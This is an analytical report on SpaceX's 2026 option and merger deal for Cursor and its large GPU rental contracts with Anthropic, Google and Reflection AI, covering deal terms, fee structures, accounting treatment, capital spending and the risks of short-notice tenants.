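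Cursor was negotiating that round until shortly before it signed with SpaceX on April 19, the same day CNBC reported on the talks. Andreessen Horowitz was expected to co-lead, with Nvidia and Thrive Capital taking part. Cursor dropped the round because of the SpaceX deal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The option agreement also put Cursor under "certain exclusivity obligations", which may have limited its freedom to bring in other investors.

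Cursor could manage without the $2 billion. Its revenue was too low to cover a large rental bill, but it could have paid one for a while from savings. Fortune (2026) found in SpaceX's May prospectus that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year, enough to rent 50,000 GPUs at $5 an hour each for more than a year if it spent the money on nothing else.

The press also reported talks about a three-way partnership with Mistral, a French AI company. The compute agreement is between SpaceX and Cursor alone, and Mistral is not a party to the merger agreement.

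### Who owed money to whom

In April, SpaceX had presented the $10 billion as payment for the companies' work together. The prospectus showed that only $1.5 billion of it was a fee for ending the option agreement. The other $8.5 billion came from the compute agreement, which called it a "deferred services fee". SpaceX would owe Cursor both fees if it decided to end the option agreement, or if it seriously broke that agreement and Cursor ended it. SpaceX could pay in shares before it listed on the stock market, but afterwards it had to pay in cash.

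The merger agreement that SpaceX and Cursor signed in June kept the same split and added a smaller payment in case competition authorities blocked the purchase. SpaceX would have had to pay in cash within 15 business days of the agreement ending.

| Outcome | Termination fee | Deferred services fee | Total owed to Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX ends the option | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
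| SpaceX signs the merger agreement but fails to complete the purchase | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Competition authorities block the purchase | $0.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $4 billion |
| SpaceX completes the purchase | None | None | None |

The termination fee was 2.5% of the purchase price, which is ordinary for a large merger. The services fee was unusual. SpaceX's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), to which the merger agreement is attached, treats it as a deferred payment for Cursor's services. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX was supplying the computing power but might also have to pay for services.

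Those services presumably included Cursor's help with Grok. But a few months of engineering help and data seem unlikely to have been worth $8.5 billion, more than four times Cursor's annual recurring revenue in February. The fee probably also compensated Cursor for giving up its funding round and tying itself to one buyer.

It is less clear what Cursor owed for the GPUs. SpaceX mentioned no charge to Cursor when it described the compute agreement, either in the summary of its prospectus or in a note to its accounts. The note covers only the joint work on models and omits the GPUs. In the same note, SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay a monthly fee for computing power, and in the summary it gave the amount, the number of GPUs and the notice period for that deal.

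Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* notes that the merger agreement refers to the compute agreement without including its terms, so it doesn't settle whether Cursor paid for the GPUs. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) listed the Cursor purchase and its new cloud services agreements as separate achievements. None of this proves that Cursor used the GPUs for free. SpaceX might have left out a charge that was small by its standards, or the two companies might have set the rent against the services fee.

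The rent would have been small compared with the rest of the deal. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 GPUs would have cost Cursor about $700 million for the 117 days between the signing and the completion of the purchase. That is 8% of the services fee and just over 1% of the purchase price, so neither side had much reason to bargain hard over the rent.

### When buying was better than refusing

Once SpaceX had signed the option, it could no longer walk away for free. Buying meant paying $60 billion for whatever Cursor was worth to it, and refusing meant paying $10 billion and not owning Cursor. Buying was therefore better if:

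value of Cursor to SpaceX − $60 billion > −$10 billion

value of Cursor to SpaceX > $50 billion

| Value of Cursor to SpaceX | Result of buying | Result of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | −$40 billion | −$10 billion | Refuse |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | Either |
| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $70 billion | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

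If Cursor was worth $55 billion to SpaceX, SpaceX would still have done better to overpay by $5 billion than to refuse to buy it. The purchase alone therefore does not prove that SpaceX thought Cursor was worth $60 billion.

Hypercall, an options-trading site, treats the deal as an option with a $10 billion premium and a $50 billion strike price (the price paid to exercise the option). These figures match the deal's totals, since SpaceX would pay $10 billion if it refused and $60 billion if it bought. But the buyer of an ordinary option pays the premium at the start, whereas SpaceX would pay the $10 billion only after refusing.

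Hypercall's online calculator also has a setting for the value of the GPU time, which is $5 billion by default. That looks much too high, because at $5 an hour it would pay for a billion GPU-hours, or 50,000 GPUs for more than two years. In any case, SpaceX could not get back GPU time that Cursor had already used, so the value of that time should not have affected the decision.

The $50 billion threshold doesn't account for SpaceX paying for Cursor in shares. If SpaceX's shares were trading 25% above what they were worth, $60 billion of them would cost its existing shareholders only $48 billion. Refusing would still cost $10 billion in cash after the listing, so the threshold would fall to $38 billion. If the shares were undervalued, the threshold would rise.

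It also leaves out the joint work. SpaceX might have kept some of the benefit, such as a better version of Grok, after refusing to buy Cursor. If that benefit was worth $5 billion, buying would be justified only if owning Cursor was worth more than $55 billion in total, including the joint work. But if SpaceX refused, Cursor could have sold itself to a competitor. According to The Next Web, Cursor had already turned down an acquisition approach from OpenAI.

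In early June, Fortune (2026) called the purchase "highly likely" because SpaceX would have to pay the fees if it cancelled. The fees made a purchase more likely, but only by lowering the value at which Cursor was worth buying from $60 billion to $50 billion. If SpaceX had decided that Cursor was worth $30 billion, it would still have been $20 billion better off refusing.

The deal limited both Cursor's risks and its possible gains. If SpaceX chose not to buy it, Cursor would stay independent and receive five times what it had been trying to raise, without giving up any shares. But if Cursor's value rose to $90 billion over the summer, SpaceX could still buy it for $60 billion. Such a rise was a real possibility, since Cursor's revenue had recently doubled in three months.

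### Whether Cursor was worth $60 billion

PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a critical note from a firm that researches private companies, calculated that SpaceX would pay 30 times Cursor's annual revenue of $2 billion. PitchBook also complained that SpaceX's announcement left unclear whether the agreement was binding and whether others could still bid. The prospectus later resolved most of this by showing that Cursor had committed itself to SpaceX, while SpaceX could leave if it paid the fees.

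PitchBook worried more about xAI, which it called the main vehicle for a "narrative premium", meaning that investors were apparently paying for a story about AI that the business did not yet support. The losses of SpaceX's AI segment made this concern reasonable, and a $60 billion purchase shortly after the listing would add to the story.

However, SpaceX would pay in shares that were even more expensive relative to revenue. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so the $1.75 trillion valuation it was aiming for was about 93 times its annual revenue. It would exchange about 3.4% of its own value for a company priced at 30 times revenue and growing very quickly. If PitchBook was right that SpaceX's valuation was inflated, paying in shares favored SpaceX over Cursor's owners.

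Cursor would also add noticeably to the AI segment's revenue. At its February rate, it brought in about $500 million a quarter, compared with $818 million for the whole segment in the first quarter. PitchBook put Cursor's daily users at more than a million, and The Next Web reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it. xAI had no comparable product, while OpenAI's Codex had three million weekly users.

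The case for the deal was that each company had what the other lacked. Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* argues that the deal solved Cursor's shortage of computing power for training and its thin margins on models bought from Anthropic and OpenAI. Futurum overstates Cursor's supply by crediting it with all of Colossus, a million H100-equivalents. Cursor had to share Colossus with Grok and, within weeks, with Anthropic.

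SpaceX mostly wanted Cursor's data, which records programmers at work. It wrote in the prospectus that it expected this data to improve Grok. It also hoped to offer its own models to more programmers through Cursor.

Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* compares the purchase with SpaceX's approach to rockets, where it cut costs by making most things itself. In AI, SpaceX would own everything from the chips to the application. The comparison is weakest for the chips, since SpaceX still bought its GPUs from Nvidia. It planned to make its own with Tesla and Intel under a plan called Terafab, but as of June the partners had not settled on any specific projects.

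Most of these arguments support a partnership better than a purchase. The compute agreement already gave Cursor the GPUs, and SpaceX expected access to Cursor's data through the collaboration. By buying Cursor, SpaceX also got its revenue and staff, and could be sure that no competitor would take over the partnership.

Ownership also had a drawback, because Cursor depended on suppliers that competed with SpaceX. When OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models, Cursor's Michael Truell replied that they served only about 5% of user traffic, according to Simplify, a site that collects company news. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux answered that usage did not show how much revenue or value the models brought in. His objection was reasonable, since programmers may save an expensive model for the few tasks where it matters most.

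### A lease, a joint project or a delayed purchase

In April, The Next Web wrote that xAI had begun renting GPUs to Cursor the week before, and that their commercial relationship therefore seemed older than the announcement. It took the view, natural at the time, that the rental came first and a larger deal then superseded it.

The documents make this less likely. The companies signed the compute agreement together with the option on April 19, four days after the Business Insider report. The merger agreement also refers to an illustrative calculation of Cursor's value per share that assumes a closing date of April 10. Lawyers may simply have used a recent share count, but the date suggests the two sides were already discussing a purchase when the GPU story came out. Business Insider's sources may have known about the GPU supply but not the option. An earlier, smaller rental contract is still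 possible, though neither company has mentioned one.

The description of the compute agreement fits a joint project better than a rental. SpaceX contributed GPUs, Cursor contributed data and engineers, and both worked on Grok and possibly on new models. SpaceX could cancel the merger if it had ended the compute agreement because of certain serious breaches by Cursor, and Cursor would then have lost its right to the $10 billion. Such a condition would be unusual for a customer whose main duty was to pay rent. But this was not a joint venture in the usual sense, because the companies announced no jointly owned business. It is not public who would have owned the joint models if SpaceX had refused to buy Cursor.

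The agreement could also have been a trial period for SpaceX to see how well the two teams worked together before deciding whether to buy Cursor. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it had done only preliminary checks on Cursor's business and technology and expected to continue them. The Next Web expected the decision to depend partly on how the joint models turned out.

If the arrangement was a trial, it was short, since SpaceX had exercised the option by June 16, eight weeks after signing. By then Cursor had released Composer 2.5, but Grok 4.5, the first jointly trained model, did not come out for another three weeks. If the trial had failed, SpaceX would have had to pay $10 billion.

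It seems likely that SpaceX had largely decided by April to buy Cursor but wanted to list on the stock market first. Cursor's board had approved a sale by the time the companies signed the option, and Cursor agreed to get its main shareholders' consent promptly. The disclosure schedules for the merger agreement, in which each side lists exceptions to its promises, also date from April 19. These preparations would have been a lot of work for a purchase that SpaceX was only considering.

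The timing of the option supports the same conclusion. News reports in April said SpaceX had until the end of the year to decide. SpaceX's prospectus described a 30-day window that would open seven trading days after the company's listing or on September 30, whichever came first. By waiting, SpaceX could pay with shares that had a market price and avoid completing a $60 billion merger during its listing. The GPU supply let the two companies start work in the meantime. Neither company has confirmed this explanation, and the option still let SpaceX decline to buy Cursor if the listing failed or Cursor's business collapsed.

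### From the merger agreement to the closing

On June 16, SpaceX disclosed that it had exercised the option and signed a binding merger agreement. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reports that this came days after SpaceX's listing. It was also apparently a little before the window in the prospectus was due to open, so the two companies may have agreed to an earlier date.

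SpaceX bought Cursor through X67 Inc., a subsidiary set up for the merger. X67 merged into Cursor, which became wholly owned by SpaceX. Cursor's shareholders exchanged their shares for $60 billion of SpaceX shares, valued at SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before the closing. SpaceX would have had to issue about 444 million shares at the listing price of $135, or about 333 million at $180.

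Fixing the value in dollars protected Cursor's owners if SpaceX's share price fell before the closing, because they would receive more shares. After the closing they carried that risk, and a lock-up period prevented them from selling immediately. Some of Cursor's employees had signed "revest agreements", which Benzinga says companies commonly use to keep important staff after an acquisition by making them stay for a time to earn their shares.

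The purchase still needed clearance from competition authorities. The agreement allowed 270 days for the closing, and up to 180 more if the authorities had not finished. The purchase closed after 59 days, on August 14. In its announcement, Cursor wrote that this completed "the acquisition process that started in April", when it had announced the partnership to speed up its training. That also suggests that the GPU supply and the purchase were linked from the start, although Cursor wrote it after the outcome was known.

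When the purchase closed, the $10 billion no longer applied. Between April and August, SpaceX supplied GPUs and Cursor supplied data and engineering, and neither is known to have paid the other in cash. The $60 billion in shares went to Cursor's owners, not to the company.

### Why rent from Cursor no longer counts as revenue

From August 14, any rent that Cursor paid for xAI's GPUs was a payment from one part of SpaceX to another. A parent company's consolidated accounts treat it and its subsidiaries as one business, so they include only revenue from outside customers. Otherwise, a company could increase its reported revenue by having its subsidiaries bill each other.

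Suppose that in one quarter Cursor earns $400 million from programmers and pays xAI $150 million for GPUs. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | xAI's rental to Cursor | Cursor | Simple sum | Consolidated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 million | $400 million | $550 million | $400 million |
| Costs | $50 million | $350 million | $400 million | $250 million |
| Profit | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million |

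The accountants remove the $150 million from both xAI's revenue and Cursor's costs, which leaves total profit unchanged. The consolidated figures would be the same if xAI charged Cursor nothing, so SpaceX's consolidated revenue after August 14 can't show whether Cursor still pays rent.

The GPUs can still save the group money. ABI Research lists CoreWeave, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten among the companies that supplied Cursor with computing power while it was independent. If Cursor moves that work to Colossus, SpaceX no longer pays those suppliers for it.

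SpaceX can't rent a GPU to anyone else while Cursor is using it. At $5 an hour, an outside customer would pay about $3,650 a month for it, all of which would be revenue. Using it for Cursor makes financial sense only if it saves at least that much or helps Cursor earn more from its own customers.

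## How renting out GPUs became a main business

On May 6, 2026, 17 days after SpaceX signed its agreement with Cursor, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of the first Colossus site. Google signed a contract in June, and the startup Reflection AI began paying in July. By December, the three customers together were due to pay SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year at that rate. The first contracts with Anthropic and Google were worth about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

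### The contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI

Anthropic announced its deal without giving a price. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years. Anthropic wanted the GPUs mainly to run Claude for its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The mix of chips at the first site matters less for running Claude than for training, because the GPUs running Claude don't all have to work on one calculation.

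The other terms are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic keeps the rights to its content, models and data.

The two companies then made the deal much larger. Anthropic said in its own prospectus, filed on October 26, that it would spend up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings and found that the new monthly rate was about 2.5 times the June rate. Neither company is known to have published a new GPU count. If the additional GPUs are newer ones at the price Google pays, the extra $1.85 billion a month would cover about 220,000 of them, on top of the original 325,000.

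Google's contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029, with a reduced fee before October while SpaceX made the GPUs available, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Verdict reports that SpaceX had until September 30 to supply all the GPUs. If it still had not done so a month later, Google could cancel immediately or keep the GPUs it had for a lower fee. Google keeps its content, models and data, as Anthropic does, according to the Dallas Express. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 29 that Google pays about $920 million a month. That suggests SpaceX met the deadline, though the figure may simply be the contract price.

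Reflection's contract is much smaller. It could total $6.3 billion, according to ChatAI's *SpaceX Signs Massive AI Infrastructure Agreement With Reflection AI*, which cites CNBC. It provides GB300s and other hardware at Colossus II, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the full monthly fee started on July 1. The ownership terms are not public, but Reflection plans to release open models, so it is unlikely to have given SpaceX the rights to them.

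| | Anthropic (June terms) | Anthropic (October terms) | Google | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 325,000 | Not known | About 110,000 | Not known |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million | $150 million |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Ends | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 | End of 2029 |
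| Either side can give 90 days' notice | After three months | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | After December 31, 2026 | After three months |
| Owner of models and data | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Google | Presumably Reflection |

SpaceX also announced two contracts without naming the customers. On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it had recently signed $6.7 billion of rentals covering six months from October. In September its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, described another deal worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1. The News International took the customer to be new in *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

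At least one of the unnamed deals was probably with Anthropic, because Anthropic's payments were due to rise by $1.85 billion a month over the same period and SpaceX is not known to have announced any other contracts large enough to explain the increase. Adding up all the published figures would therefore probably count some of the money twice. Even without the unnamed deals, the three known customers would supply half of the $100 billion annual rate of revenue that SpaceX expected to reach in December.

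### How the Cursor arrangement differed

| | Cursor | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published price for the GPUs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer stays independent | Only until August 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint model development | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| Link to a purchase | Yes, a $60 billion option | None known | None known | None known |

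The Cursor arrangement had some features of an ordinary lease. SpaceX kept the GPUs and ran the buildings, while Cursor used the machines for Composer 2.5, a model it released under its own name. But a lease normally also specifies a rent, a number of machines and an end date, and none of these is publicly known for Cursor. The only large payment known from the compute agreement is the fee SpaceX would have owed Cursor if it had not bought the company.

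The deals differed most in what SpaceX got besides money. Cursor supplied data and engineers to improve Grok. Anthropic and Google sell models that compete with Grok, so they would be unlikely to have rented GPUs from SpaceX if SpaceX could use their data or models. Google did own shares in SpaceX, but not as a result of the rental contract.

The Cursor deal probably did little to bring about the later ones. Seventeen days is very little time to learn from one customer and then negotiate renting a whole data center to another, so the two sets of talks more likely overlapped. The Anthropic deal also had a separate cause. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the first site to its other data centers. SpaceX would have had those problems without Cursor, and the GPU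 shortage would still have made other AI companies eager to rent.

Anthropic's contract is a more likely model than Cursor's for the ones that followed. Google and Reflection also agreed to a fixed monthly fee, a lower fee at the start and a 90-day exit, and The Next Web noted that the Google and Anthropic deals were similar. The Cursor agreement had no published rent, so other customers couldn't use it to judge what the GPUs were worth. It may have helped in smaller ways, by giving xAI some practice in hosting another company's work and by showing that Musk was willing to share his GPUs. But the evidence shows only that it came before the Anthropic deal, and no one involved is known to have said that one led to the other.

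### Renting GPUs out or using them for Grok

In its prospectus, SpaceX called its approach a "dual monetization strategy". It would use its GPUs for its own AI products, rent some of them to other companies, and take the rented ones back if it needed them.

At first Musk seemed reluctant to give up the GPUs for long. On May 28 he described the Anthropic deal on X as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the securities regulator much the same thing a few days later, and its prospectus stressed that it could reclaim the capacity. These statements suggest reluctance, though Musk's post may also have been meant to reassure investors that Anthropic wasn't planning to leave. By October SpaceX had agreed to keep supplying Anthropic into the spring of 2027, so any reluctance had weakened.

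In purely financial terms, SpaceX should keep a GPU for Grok only if:

value of an hour of Grok's work > rent for the hour − extra cost of serving a tenant

xAI can easily find out what its GPUs would rent for, but it mostly has to guess what they are worth to Grok, because training a model costs money now and pays off later, if at all. If xAI wanted 50,000 GPUs for two months to train a new model, it would need 73 million GPU-hours. If it could rent them out at $2.50 an hour, the new model would have to earn at least $183 million more than the old one to justify the training. At $8 an hour, it would have to earn at least $584 million more. Higher rents therefore make the same research harder to justify.

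Musk said on the August call that he expected about 10% of SpaceX's computing power to go to training Grok, and far more to running models and to rentals. At the end of June, 10% would have been 140 megawatts, enough for nearly 80,000 of the newer GPUs. xAI said it had trained Grok 4.5 on "tens of thousands" of GB300s, so 10% could be enough to train a large model, though it would leave researchers less computing power for experiments.

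He had not given up on competing. In mid-August he told Cursor's staff that he had bought their company to help xAI catch up and that he "wasn't used to losing", according to Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information based on five anonymous insiders.

By November his tone had become harsher. He reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he also warned the engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. The warning makes financial sense, since Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same kind of capacity. The chat's name sounds more like an insult from someone who would have preferred a winning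 model to rental income.

Udinmwen also writes that rent from the two companies makes up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That is too high for the third quarter, when rent was roughly $6 billion out of $14.6 billion, or about 41%. The claim may have come from the share for the whole AI segment, which was 52%. The claim could soon be true, with Anthropic and Google both paying their full fees in December.

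Around the same time, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes them as most of the team. Because video uses so much computing power, Grok Imagine was an obvious place to save GPUs for paying customers. However, SpaceX is not known to have given that reason, and it may have made the layoffs because it thought it was losing to other video generators.

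### Customers who can leave on short notice

Counting only the payments that customers cannot avoid makes the contracts look much smaller. The table uses the June terms and assumes that each customer gives notice as early as possible. It leaves out Google's reduced fees before October, which are not public.

| Contract | Value over the full term | Payments before the earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
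| Anthropic | About $45 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Google | About $30 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | About $6 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| Total | About $82 billion | About $13 billion |

SiliconANGLE reports that the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter brought $14.1 billion in contracted sales. That is close to the lower total, so SpaceX's accountants apparently counted little beyond what the customers were bound to pay. The October terms have the same weakness, and the sums are larger. If Anthropic left both agreements as soon as it could, it would pay very roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December on, out of a possible $120.5 billion.

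The Primer Desk contrasts these exits with SpaceX's capital commitments, which SpaceX can't cancel. The securities regulator had asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements in full, which it would have to do if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX replied in a letter on June 1 that its business did not depend substantially on the agreements, because it could easily rent the GPUs to someone else during the shortage or use them for its own models.

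That was a good answer in June, when large customers were competing for GPUs. It is less reassuring over several years, because Anthropic would be most likely to leave when GPUs had become cheap and plentiful. SpaceX would then have to find a new customer for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Using them for Grok would keep them in use but would not replace the rent.

By the third quarter, SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic was also clearer. Bloomberg reported that "Customer B" was indeed Anthropic, which now supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion for the quarter, and had overtaken the US government as its largest customer. The AI segment's operating profit was probably no more than $1 billion, so without Anthropic's payments the segment would have lost at least $4 billion unless SpaceX quickly found another tenant.

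Musk responds to such worries by saying that SpaceX is safer than other neoclouds because it also has Starlink and its rocket business. This is true of the company as a whole, since Starlink makes a large profit and SpaceX could survive losing Anthropic. But it would then be much harder for SpaceX to keep buying GPUs at the current rate.

SpaceX's largest tenants are also its rivals. Claude competes with Grok for programmers, and every GPU that runs Claude helps Anthropic serve more of them. During a shortage, Anthropic and Google might have had to wait for GPUs from other suppliers, and Google took the contract because it needed capacity quickly. SpaceX therefore gave up a chance to slow them down in return for money it could spend on Grok and more GPUs. Anthropic takes a risk too, since SpaceX can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would have to replace a large part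 of its computing power in that time.

### Growth, debt and aging chips

SpaceX kept buying GPUs as it rented them out. Its installed capacity rose from 1 gigawatt in March to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. In June, Wccftech reported that Colossus II had more than 550,000 GPUs and the first site had over 220,000. At about 1.8 kilowatts for each newer chip, those GPUs would use roughly 1.3 gigawatts, which is consistent with SpaceX's figure.

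SpaceX expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Musk predicted that the total at the end of 2027 would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. He wanted to build more power and cooling than that, so that no GPU would be idle for lack of electricity. He said that SpaceX would use only Nvidia chips, because he considered Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin generation the best available.

Capacity closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 means at least 7.5, or 5.5 more than at the end of 2026. SpaceX's recent expansion cost roughly $25 billion to $39 billion per gigawatt, so adding 5.5 gigawatts at that rate would cost $138 billion to $215 billion. SpaceX's cash at the end of September would cover less than half of that, and it would need a great deal of rent, new debt or new shares to pay for the rest. Musk's construction forecasts are also often optimistic.

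Johnsen argued in August that the spending was safe because new GPUs were paying for themselves in less than a year. The same costs per gigawatt work out to about $45,000 to $70,000 for each GPU and its share of the data center. To earn that back in a year, before running costs, SpaceX would have to charge:

$45,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $5.10 per hour

$70,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $8 per hour

Anthropic's average price in June was just above the lower figure, while Google's was well above both figures. Johnsen's claim is therefore plausible for the newer contracts if the customers stay for the whole year, which they have not promised to do.

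SpaceX also has to pay for the hardware before it receives the rent, as *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted about the Google contract. SpaceX paid for the hardware in the meantime with money from its listing, which raised $85.7 billion after expenses, and from its $25 billion bond sale. Interest on the bonds averages 5.855%, or about $1.5 billion a year, which is roughly half a month of Anthropic's rent at the December rate.

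SpaceX can afford the interest, but the bonds last much longer than the business they help pay for. They come due after 11.7 years on average, while GPUs usually lose most of their value within about five years and the tenants can leave on three months' notice. Leasing the hardware would reduce SpaceX's upfront costs, but the company would still owe the lease payments if the tenants left.

By October, lenders had become much more cautious. Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He meant this as an argument for SpaceX, which has such revenue, and tighter lending could help it by preventing weaker competitors from building more capacity. But if lenders were worried that customers would stop paying high prices for GPUs, SpaceX had the same problem on a larger scale.

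On the August call, Musk gave two reasons to think older chips would keep their value. AI models were getting better at a given size, so an H100 might one day run an AI as useful as a human engineer. And the supply of memory, which limits how many new chips the industry can make, was growing by only about 20% a year, while he estimated that demand was growing by 200%.

The second argument fits the market in 2026, when H100 rents were holding up. The first argument is weaker because better models also run on newer chips, and if a newer chip can do the same work for less, customers will prefer it however useful the H100 has become. Most of SpaceX's H100s are at the first Colossus site, and Anthropic, which rents the whole site, can give notice from early 2027.
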